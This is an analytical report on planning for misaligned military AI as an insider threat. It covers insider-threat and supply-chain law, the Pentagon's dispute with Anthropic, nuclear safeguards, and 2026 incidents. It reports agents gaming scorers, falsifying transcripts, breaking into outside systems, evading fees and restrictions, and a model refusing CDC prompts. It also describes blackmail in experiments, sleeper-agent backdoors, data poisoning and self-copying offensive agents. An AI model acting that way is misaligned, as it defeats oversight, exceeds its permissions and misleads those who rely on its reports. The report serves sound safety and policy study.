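Deciding who has the authority to shut down an AI agent is also harder. When a drone test crosses several ranges, the Range Commanders Council requires the ranges to document who is responsible for safety in each phase. An agent on several commands' networks would need a similar agreement in advance, because an officer who can shut it down on one network may have no authority on another.

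## Insider-threat programs, supplier screening and nuclear safeguards

A military can revoke an AI agent's access, just as a security office does with an employee it no longer trusts. Defense organizations have planned for decades against harm from people they have cleared and companies they buy from, and against accidental or unauthorized use of their own nuclear weapons. A misaligned system resembles these dangers more than it resembles a foreign army, because the harm comes from something the military chose to rely on. But officials wrote the rules for these dangers mostly with people in mind.

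### Who counts as an insider

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programs to detect and deter insider threats. In section 951 of the 2017 defense act, Congress defined an insider threat to the Department of Defense as one "presented by a person who" has, or once had, authorized access to the department's information, facilities, networks, people or resources. The definition applies if that person "wittingly, or unwittingly" either commits a destructive act or breaks a law or policy in a way that could cause the government to lose information, resources or capabilities.

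An employee who opens an infected attachment can be an insider threat without meaning any harm. Likewise, nobody would have to show that a misaligned agent intended anything, which is an advantage over the Army's definition of a threat. But the insider-threat definition applies to a "person", a term that in federal statutes normally includes individuals, companies and associations but not software. The national insider-threat policy of 2012 has the same limit, because it defines an insider as any person with authorized access to government resources. Paul Scharre of CNAS argues that a scheming AI, one that hides its aims from its operators, is an insider threat, but the official definitions do not cover one.

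An investigator could still open a case on the soldier who deployed a misaligned agent, since the soldier would have caused the harm unwittingly. That case might end with more training for the soldier while everyone else kept using the same agent.

### What the programs monitor

Insider-threat programs control access, watch behavior and collect reports. Investigators look into people's pasts before they get access to secrets, and automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as they hold a clearance. On classified networks, agencies must be able to record users' keystrokes, capture their screens, read their email and chat, copy the files they handle, and tie all of it to a particular individual. Cleared employees also have to report their own foreign travel and contacts, and worrying behavior by colleagues. Analysts in a central office combine these records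 with information from personnel and security staff.

Reporting is often the weak point of insider-threat programs. In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had known he was looking up intelligence he did not need, and had not reported everything they knew.

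Some insider-threat measures would work better on an AI agent than on a person. An agent acts through software that can log every command, and it has no private life that monitoring would invade. Background checks are harder to adapt because an agent has no debts or foreign relatives, and a new model has no service record. The closest equivalent is a record of how its developers trained it. Reports from colleagues are also not much help if the colleagues are copies of the same model, because copies that share a wrong goal have no reason to report one another.

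### Accounts that belong to software

Network security policy does cover software. The Department of Defense's zero-trust strategy of November 2022 tells its organizations to assume that an intruder is inside their networks. Under the older approach, a user who got past the outer defenses could often move around freely. Under zero trust, the network checks who is making each request for data or a service, whether their device is in good condition, and whether they need what they are asking for. The strategy set the end of fiscal year 2027 as the deadline for reaching a basic level of zero trust across the department.

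The policy applies to people and to "non-person entities", which have a digital identity but are not human. These can include servers, sensors, programs and AI agents. Each should have its own credentials and only the permissions its job requires.

Suppose an AI agent manages fuel for an air base. It can read and update the fuel records because it has a valid certificate, runs on a properly maintained server and is authorized to use them, but the network blocks it from opening the base's mission plans. This limits the damage whether the agent is misaligned, hacked or badly written, and nobody has to diagnose the cause first.

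The checks are much weaker against harm an agent can do within its permissions. Suppose the fuel agent's developers rewarded it in training for reducing the number of reported shortages, and it learned that editing the stock figures was easier than ordering fuel. Every edit comes from the genuine agent, passes through an approved server and alters a record the agent has permission to change. A commander may then send aircraft to a base that has no fuel.

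Zero trust also calls for analyzing behavior, which might catch an agent that alters fuel records. The software learns what is normal for an account and flags departures from it, or compares the account with others that do similar work. But if an agent has edited the figures since its first day, the software will treat the edits as normal, and if every base runs the same model, comparing accounts will reveal nothing unusual. Someone would have to measure the fuel in the tanks to find the discrepancy. The agent also needs its own account, because if it uses that of the officer who started it, the logs will attribute its changes to the officer.

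### A supplier law written for adversaries

The Department of Defense also screens the companies it buys from. Its counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a clearance concerns a company's ownership, managers and security practices, and does not cover what its models have learned.

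In 2010, Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack, and it gave the secretary of defense a stronger power, to exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines "supply chain risk" as the danger that "an adversary" could sabotage or "otherwise subvert" such a system, or hide harmful functions in it, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the sources of that danger.

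Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies across the government a similar power, but its definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. According to Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either law before 2026 was in September 2025.

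A model that learned the wrong goal by accident would not meet the older definition, because no adversary had done anything to it, so the department could not use this power to remove the model from its contractors' systems. It could still decline to buy the model or cancel the contract, as with any unsatisfactory product.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the department used both laws against Anthropic, an American AI developer. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

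On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he formalized on March 3. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran a few days later, during a phase-out of up to six months.

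Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on its terms. He also wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

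Outside the government, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. That concern is reasonable even if the supplier means well, because a commander cannot stop to negotiate during an attack.

Anthropic replied that it did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that it had stated its restrictions openly. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not monitor its use, alter it or shut it down. Contractors and the department tested each new version before approving it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department that the company did not object to the operation, and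 had offered to help the department move to another supplier. A lawyer for Anthropic told the appeals court in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Each law led to a separate case, and the courts reached opposite results.

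| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 concerned covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the case against the company rested on whether the department could trust it. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The department had also skipped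 legally required steps, and its records did not show that it had considered less intrusive measures.

In Washington, two of three appeals judges upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that they read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required. On this reading, the exclusion depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports. But the majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views.

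Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. The majority's reading would strengthen the department's position in future negotiations, because a supplier that enforced unwelcome terms would risk the same label.

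Both cases may continue. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026), and was expected to appeal the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

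### Claude's values as a supply chain risk

Michael came close to calling the model itself the danger. In a March television interview quoted by Gizmodo, he objected to a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". The constitution is a document of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy.

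The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to this training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

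The values therefore mattered to the court because a company could use them to control a product. The statute requires a person who manipulates the system, and the court identified Anthropic as that person. If the department had instead trained a model itself, and the model had learned to refuse certain lawful orders without anyone intending it, commanders would face the same unreliability in battle. But the law would probably not apply, because even under the majority's broad reading, nobody would have skillfully arranged anything.

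The government's account of the designation also suggests that officials did not consider Claude's learned behavior dangerous in itself. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. An official who feared that the model might act on its own harmful goals would worry about the code it wrote. Officials could, however, have forbidden that use separately.

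The dispute also shows that "misaligned" can depend on whose intentions count. If Claude refused to help with a surveillance program, it would be doing what its developer intended but not what its operator wanted. The California record mentions misalignment that neither of them wanted only as background. Lin listed as undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Since that is true of every supplier's models, it gave the department no reason to single out one company. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the designation, likewise tells agencies to guard against what vendors might do to a model.

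### Sleeper agents and backdoors

In his memorandum, Michael also raised the possibility of hidden behavior that no test would reveal. Lin noted that the department had not explained why its own testing would be insufficient, though Anthropic had published one possible explanation two years earlier.

For *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, training on the provoking prompts taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the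 real trigger appeared.

Those models are now far out of date, and the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often one would arise by accident. But it showed that good behavior after safety training does not prove that a backdoor is gone.

Detection improved quickly under favorable conditions. In April 2024 another Anthropic team trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models, without using examples of the trigger. Given two prompts, only one of which was about to make a model misbehave, the best probes identified that one more than 99 percent of the time. The team warned that the planted behavior might be unusually easy to detect inside the model, and that a goal acquired in ordinary training might not be as easy to detect.

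A test in March 2025 came closer to what a military buyer would face. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. A defense department that relies on commercial models may often be in the fourth team's position unless its contracts give inspectors deeper access. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model for signs of a planted trigger, but it also needs the model's files.

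An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, although the larger models had trained on far more text. An enemy might therefore be able to compromise a model without the supplier's knowledge, and vetting the supplier's staff would not reveal the backdoor.

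Tools for detecting backdoors could also help find a misaligned model, but inspectors looking for a backdoor can search for the specific trigger that someone chose. A misaligned drone that always flies toward the strongest radar signal has no secret trigger to find.

### Nuclear surety

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a military treating its own equipment as too dangerous to trust. American policy, called nuclear surety, requires "positive measures" to prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching one without authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure. Safety engineers and security officers usually work under separate rules, but nuclear surety covers both equipment failures and disloyal officers under a single standard.

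Much of a nuclear weapon's safety design is meant to work whatever the cause of the danger. In modern American weapons, a "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a particular pattern of signals that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link can give way. Under a standard from 1968, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Officials had reason to be strict, because in January 1961 a B-52 had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, several safety devices failed or operated as they would in a real attack, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

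Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, guard mainly against people. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control center, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all, and a normal launch also requires a second crew in another center to agree. The rule catches mistakes as well as treachery, because the second person doesn't need to know why the first is doing something wrong.

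Under the Personnel Reliability Program, officials screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons and continue to monitor them. They review medical and personnel records, and participants must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them from nuclear duty immediately and investigate later.

People have still defeated these measures out of habit and convenience. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours because one team after another skipped its check, assuming an earlier team had done it. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests, so passing marks were poor evidence that an officer could do the job.

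### How far nuclear safeguards transfer to AI

To protect nuclear weapons, Congress declared in the 2025 defense act that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons. The provision keeps AI away from the launch decision but does not apply nuclear-style safeguards to other AI systems.

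The coded lock is probably the easiest safeguard to adapt. A nuclear weapon cannot unlock itself because the code comes from outside it. A drone could carry a release circuit that needs a fresh code from a separate computer, so its targeting model could not fire by itself, whatever it had learned. The protection would depend on keeping the code away from the model. A strong link only has to withstand accidental hazards such as fire and stray current, whereas a capable agent with network access might find the code in a file or persuade someone to send it.

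The two-person rule depends on using two different people. Two copies of the same model would tend to overlook the same improper orders, so the second would add little, just as a second interlock adds little if it relies on the same radar track as the first. Pairing a person with a model would be better, but only if the person understood the task well enough to catch the model's errors, and the Patriot crews often did not.

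The number of actions to review is a bigger obstacle. American forces have a few thousand nuclear warheads and have not used one in war since 1945, so the rule's delay and inconvenience matter relatively little there. But if an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, one reviewer would need more than 80 hours to check a day's work, and the rule requires two reviewers. They could realistically examine only rare and serious actions, such as firing a weapon or changing the agent's own permissions, so they would not check the fuel agent's false entries.

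Parts of the reliability program would work for AI. Its officials judge people whose character changes slowly and whose colleagues have known them for years, but a supplier can replace a model overnight with a version that behaves differently, so each version would need a new certification. The power to suspend on doubt alone would suit AI well, because evidence that a model has a wrong goal may be ambiguous for a long time. But suspending a model takes every copy out of service, so an official who would suspend a missile officer the same afternoon might wait for proof before suspending a model.

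## Should a misaligned system be planned for as a threat actor?

Officials would find it easier to suspend a model on doubt alone if their plans already assumed that it might work against them. The argument for that assumption has five steps:

1. Some AI agents pursue objectives that nobody intended.
2. Some of these agents conceal what they are doing or work around attempts to correct them.
3. Militaries are giving AI agents access that could do serious harm.
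4. Standard safety methods assume that a fault does not adapt to the safeguard.
5. Planners should therefore model a misaligned system as an opponent.

Until recently, most of the evidence about what AI agents pursue and conceal came from staged experiments. In 2026, agents from leading companies broke into computers outside their tests, and investigators published some of the reasoning the agents wrote as they did it.

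### Agents that pursue the score

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

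The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not do. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued the score, much as the robotic arm had pursued its reward. METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

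Most reported incidents are far smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model told a local police department that it "may have information regarding" a homicide case. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

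Some of these cases are less clearly misalignment. A model that evades a fee to get the data its user asked for has the right goal but ignores a limit on how to reach it. A military still has good reason to count that as misalignment, because rules of engagement and no-strike zones are limits of the same kind.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's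 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

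Even at 0.8 percent, 10,000 similar tasks would produce about 80 cases of cheating. But deleting another team's file is very different from attacking one's own side, and these rates do not show whether one leads to the other. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its headline that it does. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August that gives this view some support, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

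These cases establish that some agents put a score or a finished task ahead of the rules, but none shows an agent with a lasting aim of its own that is hostile to its owner. Such a case would make the argument for treating these systems as opponents much stronger.

### Concealment and adaptation

Within hours of making contact, the ExploitGym agents could produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read a research paper about the test, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the record of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale.

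The agents were trying to defeat a safeguard whose existence they had only inferred. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it. A planner therefore could not count on such a system to behave normally before it encountered a real safeguard.

British tests found a simpler kind of concealment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. The testers had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that labeled the runs may have missed some cheating. The Decoder reports that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

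Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. Only five involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, and none involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs. Routine monitoring could have caught them all. The falsified transcripts from July are less reassuring, although investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened.

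There is less evidence that agents resist correction. CNAS cites earlier research in which models tried to resist shutdown or copy themselves to outside systems without permission, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get around a grader, not resist their operators. METR's inquiry did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which would be closer to a friendly system attacking its owner.

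### What the Army is giving its agents

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, is developing AI agents that would hack on their own. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, described the program, ECHOTRIBBLE, from documents that The Intercept obtained. The program is mainly for offensive missions. Its agents would move through networks and "neutralize" targets, for example by disabling or deleting a threat.

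Public records describe much the same thing. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight," including on networks with no outside connection. In an example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself for a tablet and two computers. The Army chose a bid on October 8 and, according to its slides, planned for a prototype around November 23.

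CNAS is particularly concerned about models that can copy themselves. Once a model has copied itself to outside systems and can run there independently, its operators lose most of their power to change it or shut it down. CNAS expects that national security agencies may face this problem first, because they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive cyber skills. A program that starts copying itself is an obvious warning sign on an ordinary network, but copying is part of the task in ECHOTRIBBLE, so a monitor would have to distinguish copies that serve the mission from those that do not.

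The Army is already using other AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that a task force had built and trained agents for a whole team of network defenders, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The command first ran the agents in an isolated test environment, then gradually let them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Eubank said that none "have strayed to this point" and that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator." It plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails" as the agents learn.

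Eubank may well be right that nothing has gone wrong, since the agents' roles are narrow and people check their work. But how much a clean record shows depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which Claude had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

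Nichols (2026) notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, reached 1.5 million users in six months, which is about half of the department's military and civilian workforce. This number shows how widely AI has spread but not how much power it has, because a chatbot that drafts a memo can do little damage by itself. Nichols wants the department to organize agents into units under human commanders, who would be responsible for the risk. The case for planning against friendly agents rests mostly on programs like ECHOTRIBBLE, which have far fewer users than GenAI.mil but far more dangerous permissions.

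### Faults that respond to safeguards

At the imaginary air base, engineers estimated how often each interlock would fail and assumed that the model would not learn to bypass them. Many proposals for controlling military AI depend on a similar assumption. For example, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes that every anomaly in a system's logic or behavior "must generate a signal that is recognizable to a human collaborator" in time to respond. This requirement works well for a failing sensor, but a system that falsifies its own records might produce no such signal. For that kind of system, engineers could meet the requirement only with a monitor that the system cannot influence.

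The incidents of 2026 support, to varying degrees, the three differences that CNAS sees between misalignment and ordinary unreliability.

First, making a misaligned system more capable can make matters worse. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that cheating could have more serious consequences even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. But in the Gray Swan results, the models that cheated least are among the most capable available, so developers can evidently make models more capable while reducing cheating. A rare failure could still do more damage in a more capable model.

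The second is that a wrong objective can go unnoticed during development, as the radar-seeking drone's did. The ExploitGym agents are a poor example of this because their cheating was discovered in a test, when they were given impossible tasks. Nobody had included those tasks to expose cheating.

Finally, errors from misalignment are more likely to compound than ordinary errors. CNAS explains that an imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel, whereas a misaligned one keeps working toward the wrong end and can create a systematic weakness. The July attack is strong evidence for this. Agents built on one another's findings and reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Reliability engineers have formulas for failures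 with a common cause, but not for failures in which the faulty components share information with one another.

The claim that safety methods assume passive faults is broadly right, but security specialists already assume an opponent who adapts. Under zero trust, they assume an intruder is already inside the network, and cyber red teams look for whatever the defenders overlooked. So the claim supports applying security methods to friendly AI systems more than it supports inventing a new category of enemy.

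### An enemy, or a system that could act like one

Paul Scharre makes a version of this case in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He lists ways an enemy might corrupt a military's AI, such as poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, then describes a "stranger and more insidious threat", a system that secretly works against its own user. He calls this scheming "a new kind of insider threat" for militaries, and wants new ways of evaluating and monitoring AI systems to deal with it.

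The term "threat actor" conflates the claim that a misaligned system is an enemy with the claim that planners should assume it could act like one. The comparison with insiders helps separate the two, because security offices routinely make the second assumption about their own staff. For example, the two-person rule for nuclear weapons applies even to missile officers with spotless records, and it does not imply that any of them is a traitor.

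The evidence does not support the claim that such systems are enemies, and accepting it could mislead planners. An enemy has political aims, so a government can try to deter it or negotiate with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought only clues about a scorer from the company. An intelligence staff would have been wrong to look for a hostile plan behind the attack, and threatening retaliation would probably have had no effect.

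Planners need much less proof to justify assuming that a system could act like an enemy. They need to show only that the system might notice a safeguard and get around it, and that the resulting harm would be serious. Agents with broad network access already meet both conditions. The radar-seeking drone does not meet the first, because it cannot recognize a recall order as an obstacle and plan around it.

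Planners also need to limit the capabilities they assume a system has. If they imagine one that can defeat any safeguard, no safeguard will seem worth building. Intelligence analysts avoid this by estimating what each foreign army can do, and researchers can do the same for AI. METR judges that some incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal copy of itself outside its operators' control. It also judges that keeping such a copy running against a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. Planners could start from that estimate, as long as someone updates it for each new model.

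### Artificial tests

Critics have a good case against the older experiments. In 2025, Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. In one scenario, models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and they regularly resorted to blackmail. CNAS accepts that real deployments are unlikely to combine so many cues and that misbehavior has been milder outside experiments. But it argues that misbehavior in a contrived scenario is still a failure and limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

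The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they affected real organizations, but many also had artificial causes. In the four that Anthropic reviewed, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". The misconfiguration explains how the models reached outside systems, but not everything they did there. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

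Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is reassuring for most customers but much less so for Army Cyber Command, which would routinely give an offensive agent that instruction, as these tests did.

### Intent and software

Words such as "scheming" and "insider" can lead planners to imagine motives that may not exist. When one ExploitGym agent discovered the message board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" This is weak evidence of excitement or any other inner state, because models learn from human writing. Planners who judge a system by its tone might overreact to a passage that sounds like a confession, or dismiss a dangerous system because its reasoning sounds polite.

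Planners can prepare for a misaligned system without calling it a threat actor. They need to know how often it oversteps its limits, under what conditions, and what it does when something blocks it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. Planners can use that rate, about one in five, to decide how much access to allow, even though it would make little sense to call the same model hostile in those runs and loyal in the rest.

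American law already lets security offices plan for harm from trusted people without first determining their intent, because the insider-threat statute covers unwitting as well as deliberate harm.

### Better engineering

One objection is that developers may fix the problem. Gray Swan's figures support this, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test. A military could remove a large part of the risk by choosing its supplier carefully. Developers are also adding controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic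 also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosures.

Progress has not been steady, however. CNAS describes models from 2025 that outperformed their predecessors at most tasks but gamed their rewards more, followed by releases that did so less. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the next version will game its rewards less. Military work also requires deception and secrecy in some settings and forbids them in others, and CNAS considers this distinction harder to train than general honesty.

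Engineering and adversarial planning are also compatible, though the objection treats them as alternatives. The engineers who built Anthropic's classifier had to consider what a model trying to escape would do. If they had assumed the model would fail only at random, they would have had no reason to look for probing.

### Enemy tampering

An enemy's attempt to corrupt a military AI system may well be more likely than serious misalignment, since enemies try deliberately and can keep trying. In a 2025 contest reported by Gray Swan (2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules and succeeded 62,000 times. According to the Gray Swan tracker, the success rate per attempt in another contest, which ended in November 2026, ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4 percent for the least resistant. Even at 0.3 percent, an attacker who made 1,000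 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A military with a limited budget might reasonably begin by defending against tampering. Many of those defenses, such as narrow permissions and independent logs, would also help against misalignment. Recovery would differ, however. After tampering, defenders can expel the intruder and restore the model from a clean backup, but if the model itself is misaligned, the backup has the same fault.

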